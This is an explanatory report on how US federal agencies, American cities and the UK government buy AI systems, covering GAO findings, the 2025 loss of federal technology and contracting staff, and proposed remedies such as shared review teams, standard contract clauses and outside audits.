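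The claims team at the Department of Veterans Affairs found the department's standard contract language for AI outdated and its security terms too weak to protect veterans' information. The team started writing its own language and told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that standard wording for the whole government would help.

Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology said no universal AI tests exist, because the systems vary so much. GSA runs the same set of tests on successive models for its USAi platform, partly to see whether a new version justifies a higher price.

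The Army rejected a proposal for targeting software on its XM-30 combat vehicle that would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. Recognizing that this price was too high took no technical expertise, but other costs are harder to spot. Staff on an Army project to build shared AI infrastructure said that buyers often budget for training a model but forget the computing needed to run it for years.

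Agencies also get some AI without planning to buy it. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot GSA had not asked for. An agency that gets AI this way may have no AI terms in its contract and may not have had an expert look at the product.

### Lessons that nobody wrote down

In his memorandum, Vought told agencies to share what they learn about buying AI, including contract wording, through an online collection that GSA would build. GAO found that none of the four purchasing agencies systematically recorded lessons, because their own policies did not require it.

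VA tried a system that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. It dropped the system in January 2023, before full use, because the improvement over existing tools did not justify the cost. Nobody recorded what the team learned, although VA has several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention. FEMA also did not record its feedback on its damage-assessment tool, including that the tool had trouble telling types of dwelling apart. By February 2026, DHS had retired both of the FEMA systems that GAO examined, so much of what FEMA learned from them may now be known only to the people involved.

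Two programmes, Maven and USAi, did better. Maven gave several vendors small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger ones, and it tightened its requirements in each later contract. For USAi, GSA reused terms that had worked in earlier purchases. Officials at all the agencies told GAO that they had to work out how to buy AI on their own, so those elsewhere could have used these lessons.

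All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to require such records. DHS planned to update its guidance by July 2026. According to k4i's blog post *The Federal Government's AI Amnesia Problem*, the deadlines were 31 July for DHS and 1 August for VA, while Defense and GSA gave no dates in their public replies. GAO listed all four recommendations as open when it published them in April. Both deadlines have passed, but it is unclear whether either department met its deadline.

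### The staff who left in 2025

Most of GAO's interviews were about purchases made before the Trump administration cut the federal workforce. Separately, GAO found that nearly 378,000 employees left 22 large agencies during 2025, while the agencies hired about 127,000. Their combined workforce shrank by more than 11% between December 2024 and January 2026.

Agencies also lost 19,519 technology staff between 20 January and 31 December 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026). They hired only about one technologist for every eight or nine who left, so the net loss was 17,228. Agencies laid off only about 450 of those who left. Most of the rest retired, resigned or took an offer to leave with several months' pay, though many former employees dispute that they left by choice. The figures include telecommunications and general IT staff, so they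 don't show how many people who could evaluate an AI system have left.

In spring 2025, GSA dismissed a whole team of such people: 18F, the consultancy that had taught agencies to demand working code every few weeks. 18F had about 90 staff, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How Trump’s OPM director wants to attract tech talent* (2025). The administration also dismissed dozens of people from the US Digital Service, a similar team in the White House, and more than 20 others later resigned.

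GSA's management called 18F non-critical. The office had critics long before 2025, partly because it was supposed to cover its costs by charging the agencies it helped, and GSA's inspector general found in 2016 that it had lost about $32 million in its first few years. But agencies that wanted a second opinion on a vendor's proposal could hire 18F without running a competition. They now have to find that help elsewhere, perhaps from another vendor.

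Roughly 40,000 civilians worked in the government's main job category for contracting before the cuts. The more recent figures are for individual agencies. GSA lost 30% of its acquisition workforce in 2025, according to FedScoop's *GSA procurement leader says ‘community readiness’ poses challenge to acquisition overhaul* (2026). GAO's *Veterans Affairs* (2026) reports that VA cut its contracting staff by about 15% between April and November 2025, to 2,658, which implies a loss of about 470 people.

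VA also intends to centralise its purchasing offices, but by February 2026 it had no full plan for doing so. The trade publication U.S. Medicine, citing GAO's investigators, explains that OMB had told the department to make the cuts first and plan the reorganisation afterwards. GAO recommends planning first, so that an agency can see which skills it is about to lose.

### More purchasing through GSA

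In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to move purchases of common goods and services, including IT, to GSA. The aim was to reduce duplicate contracts and increase efficiency. *GSA's centralization push is a return to its roots* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that GSA's acting acquisition chief defended the policy as a return to the agency's founding purpose, which a commission under former president Herbert Hoover set out 77 years ago. The case for central purchasing is particularly strong for AI, because a team that buys language models every week should soon know more about them than an agency that buys one every three years.

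Bloomberg Government's *IT Buying Consolidation Slows Use of Governmentwide Contracts* (2026) found that agencies slowed new awards in fiscal 2025 and spent more through existing contracts. The average new order on government-wide contracts rose about 9%, from $394,000 to $429,000. Larger orders are to be expected from consolidation, but they don't show that agencies got better prices or terms.

GSA took on this work while losing almost a third of the people who do it. Jeffrey Koses, its senior procurement executive, said in February 2026 that GSA had lost both long-serving leaders and entry-level staff. He suggested that losing entry-level staff may be the greater worry because GSA has to build its next generation of buyers. Contracting officers also had to learn new rules. Koses's colleagues cut the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) by a quarter, or nearly 484 pages, in five and a half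 months, and then had one month to explain it. A 43-day government shutdown followed at around that time. Koses said GSA was "not there" yet on retraining, and that people who have done something one way for 20 years also have to unlearn it.

The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Assessment of GSA’s Management and Performance Challenges for Fiscal Year 2026* (October 2025) listed the reorganisation first among the agency's significant challenges. The list also included the award and administration of contracts.

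In November 2026, GSA's purchasing arm announced that it aimed to hire 1,000 employees, many of them at entry level (Robles, 2026, *GSA procurement shop aims to hire 1,000 employees with an entry-level emphasis*). That would address the gap Koses described, but new recruits will need several years of learning from experienced colleagues before they can negotiate with a large AI developer on equal terms.

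The military has similar problems. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Purdy* quotes a description of the Space Force's acquisition staff as stressed and overworked. The service needed waivers from Defense Secretary Hegseth's office to replace some of the people it lost, and in some cases it rehired the same people. It has since created a ten-week course in programme management, testing and contracting for new acquisition officers. Lawyers at Inside Government Contracts (2026) warn vendors to expect slower awards, decisions and payments across the Defense Department. They note that GAO's review of the cuts documented large losses of staff but did not examine individual purchases.

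### What the new recruits can do

The administration's main response to the shortage of technologists is the US Tech Force, which it launched in December 2025 to hire engineers and other specialists, mostly early in their careers, for two years. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, wanted 1,000 hires by the end of March 2026, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). It had about 500 by mid-November. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said the programme was "going really well", according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

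Even the Tech Force's full 1,000 recruits would replace only about 6% of the technology staff lost in 2025. That figure slightly understates the programme's potential value, because a good machine-learning engineer may be more useful in an AI purchase than several of the people who left. But the Tech Force recruits engineers to build and modernise systems, so officers writing AI contracts may be no better off unless agencies also put some of those engineers on purchasing teams.

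OPM has other recruiting schemes. In August it told agencies to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans and set a goal that at least 33% of outside hires be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). In July, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (Robles, 2026) reported that the Corps, a fellowship for young technologists, had just graduated its largest class. Fortune (2026) had described the fellowship as gutted in 2025. Both accounts can be true because fellows serve two years, so most of that class probably started before the cuts.

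Officials and critics disagree about how much harm the departures did. Kupor correctly told Nextgov/FCW that the government had lacked technical skills for years before this administration, and GAO's interviews support this. The federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, conceded that there had been "quite a bit of disruption" but said he had not seen major system failures across the government. Nextgov/FCW reported that the departures stalled an overhaul of a system for tracking diseases such as tuberculosis, slowed the modernisation of tax systems, and put a health insurance programme for postal workers at risk of failing.

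Max Stier, who runs the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that promotes better government, complained that the 2025 staff cuts had removed a disproportionate number of the young, technically skilled employees the government now wants. The share of federal employees under 30 fell from 8.9% to 7.9%. Stier also fears that the administration will choose new staff for loyalty rather than expertise. Tillipman and Schooner, who both write on procurement law, describe the acquisition workforce as smaller, more junior and in many respects less experienced than a generation ago. Some of that decline must predate 2025, so replacing the staff lost that year would not fully reverse it.

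The studies of retirements and workload suggest that federal AI contracts will get worse, through less competition and more renegotiation. None of this evidence establishes whether they already have, and faults in the contracts that offices signed in 2025 and 2026 after losing staff may not appear for some years.

### Purchases that cities never review

City governments usually have fewer specialists than federal agencies. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the seven cities could not develop AI themselves, so they depended on what vendors offered.

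For a large purchase, a city typically publishes a request for proposals, scores the bids, has specialists review the favourite and negotiates a contract. A lot of AI never goes through these steps, because employees can use a government payment card for purchases below a set price, and some tools are free. One city's generative AI pilot cost $5. In another city, the IT director had little way of knowing what departments bought for less than a five-figure sum. An employee there had used a free transcription tool that did not collect data with proper consent and could have passed on residents' information.

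Cities set these price limits to concentrate their checks on the riskiest purchases. Price is an adequate guide to risk for goods like school buses and pencils, but a free chatbot can expose as much confidential information as an expensive one. Gifts can also escape review. Palantir once donated predictive policing software to New Orleans.

Cities also acquire AI through existing contracts. A city may "piggyback" on another government's contract, often without renegotiating its terms. Or a vendor may add AI to software the city already uses. Six of the 19 interviewees had struggled to turn off such features in products their cities could not easily do without. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker.

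Johnson and colleagues conclude that governments most often acquire AI by these informal routes, but interviews with 19 people can't establish that. The number of tools also matters less than what they do. A hundred free transcription accounts may do less harm than one badly chosen fraud-scoring tool. But smaller places with fewer IT staff are unlikely to have tighter control than the seven cities studied, most of which were medium-sized or large.

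### When a city does ask questions

Even governments that review their technology purchases are short of skill. A privacy specialist in one city described asking vendors for a statistic on how well their models fitted the data, without knowing what value would be acceptable. Another team bought a chatbot and never discussed with the vendor that it might give wrong answers. When one city could not reach a vendor, it found that its contract allowed only five support calls.

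Vendors often refused to answer questions, such as how accurate their systems were for each demographic group or whether they trained their models on the city's data. Whether a purchase then went ahead depended on who had the power to stop it. In one city, where policy required an AI review, the official in charge stopped a purchase after the vendor called basic performance figures "proprietary". Reviewers elsewhere could only advise, and purchases went ahead without the information.

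Interviewees disagreed about who should test a system after a city buys it. Four had evaluated systems themselves. One of them worked for a city whose gunshot-detection vendor supplied neither results nor advice on how to measure them, so staff devised their own measures. Seven thought monitoring and audits were the vendor's job, but the interviewees who did this work themselves generally found it worthwhile.

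The best-known figures for the states come from the annual survey by NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers. In 2024 about half of the officers reported that staff in their own offices used generative AI in daily work, and in 2025 about four-fifths did. These answers measure how fast AI has spread, but not how many states have someone who can judge a vendor's test results. A question about that would be more useful in the next survey.

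### The shortage in the United Kingdom

The British government's *State of Digital Government Review*, published in January 2025, put public spending on digital technology at about £26 billion a year and the public sector's digital and data workforce at nearly 100,000. It found that limits on pay and staff numbers push public bodies towards outside contractors, who cost about three times as much as permanent employees. Departments that use contractors to meet headcount targets also keep less of the knowledge in-house.

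The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits central government for Parliament, reported in 2023 that digital specialists made up about 4.5% of the civil service, compared with 8 to 12% in industry. In its January 2025 report, *Government's approach to technology suppliers*, the NAO estimated that government spends at least £14 billion a year with digital suppliers, and found that too few people in government understand both technology and contracts. It wanted departments to involve their technical experts before deciding what to buy.

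That is very close to what the VA claims team told GAO, although the British shortage built up over years of uncompetitive pay rather than from a sudden loss of staff like the American one. Reversing the 2025 cuts would therefore probably still leave American agencies with a similar shortage. Neither government's figures show how many staff could evaluate a language model, but they must be a small fraction of the totals.

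### Evidence for the remedies

Governments are trying several ways to manage with the staff they have. The evidence for all of them is thin.

A shared team can test a product once for many agencies. GSA does some of this through USAi, and the British government planned a centre of excellence for digital purchasing in 2025. Three of the seven cities in the interview study had created an AI review separate from the normal purchasing process so that it could also cover free tools. One of them built the review into a central system that handles nearly all its purchases, and staff there were fairly confident of catching any AI. Nobody has compared what went wrong in cities with and without such reviews. A shared team can't replace an agency's own test letters, and one decision can end its help to every agency at once, as happened to 18F's clients.

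Standard clauses are another remedy. Officials at all the agencies in GAO's study wanted vetted wording, and all seven cities already had templates for IT contracts. Several borrowed from the GovAI Coalition's documents, though most planned to use only the parts they liked. Three interviewees regretted how they had negotiated a contract, but only after harm had appeared. A good template might have prevented some of these problems, though it can't help when an employee signs up for a tool without any negotiation. Piggybacking could also spread good terms as easily as bad ones. If one city secures a right to test a system, every city that joins its contract may get the same right without paying a lawyer to negotiate it.

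Koses described the rewritten FAR as "a move away from templates", which is a little odd because GSA is about to recruit many beginners, who will probably need templates. Experienced officers may well write better contracts with more freedom, as the Pakistani experiment suggests.

Outside auditors bring skill that an agency lacks. Some cities pay consultants or work with university researchers, and several interviewees wanted an independent body to certify products before cities buy them. But an auditor has only the access that the contract gives, so a vendor that refuses to show a city its error rates by group can also refuse to show them to the city's auditor.

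New York City's law on hiring software requires an independent bias audit. When Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024), they found published audits from only 18. This doesn't prove that the others broke the law, because employers could decide for themselves whether it covered their software. A public buyer can avoid this weakness by naming the system and the audit date in the contract.

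AI tools might let a small contracting staff do more. Josh Gruenbaum, who then ran GSA's purchasing arm, suggested in August 2025 that they could be "game changers" for the FAR overhaul. Koses treated their effect on contracting officers as an open question. Companies that challenge contract awards have already filed complaints citing cases that do not exist, which officials have to spend time checking.

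British trials of Microsoft's Copilot assistant produced mixed results for office work. In one, about 20,000 civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A smaller evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found that users liked the tool but found no evidence that it made them more productive. Both trials took place in late 2024, and models have improved a lot since, so the results probably understate what an officer could save today. Neither trial measured whether Copilot improved contract drafting. GSA could test this by having officers draft the same AI order with and without a current model, and having experienced lawyers grade the drafts blind.
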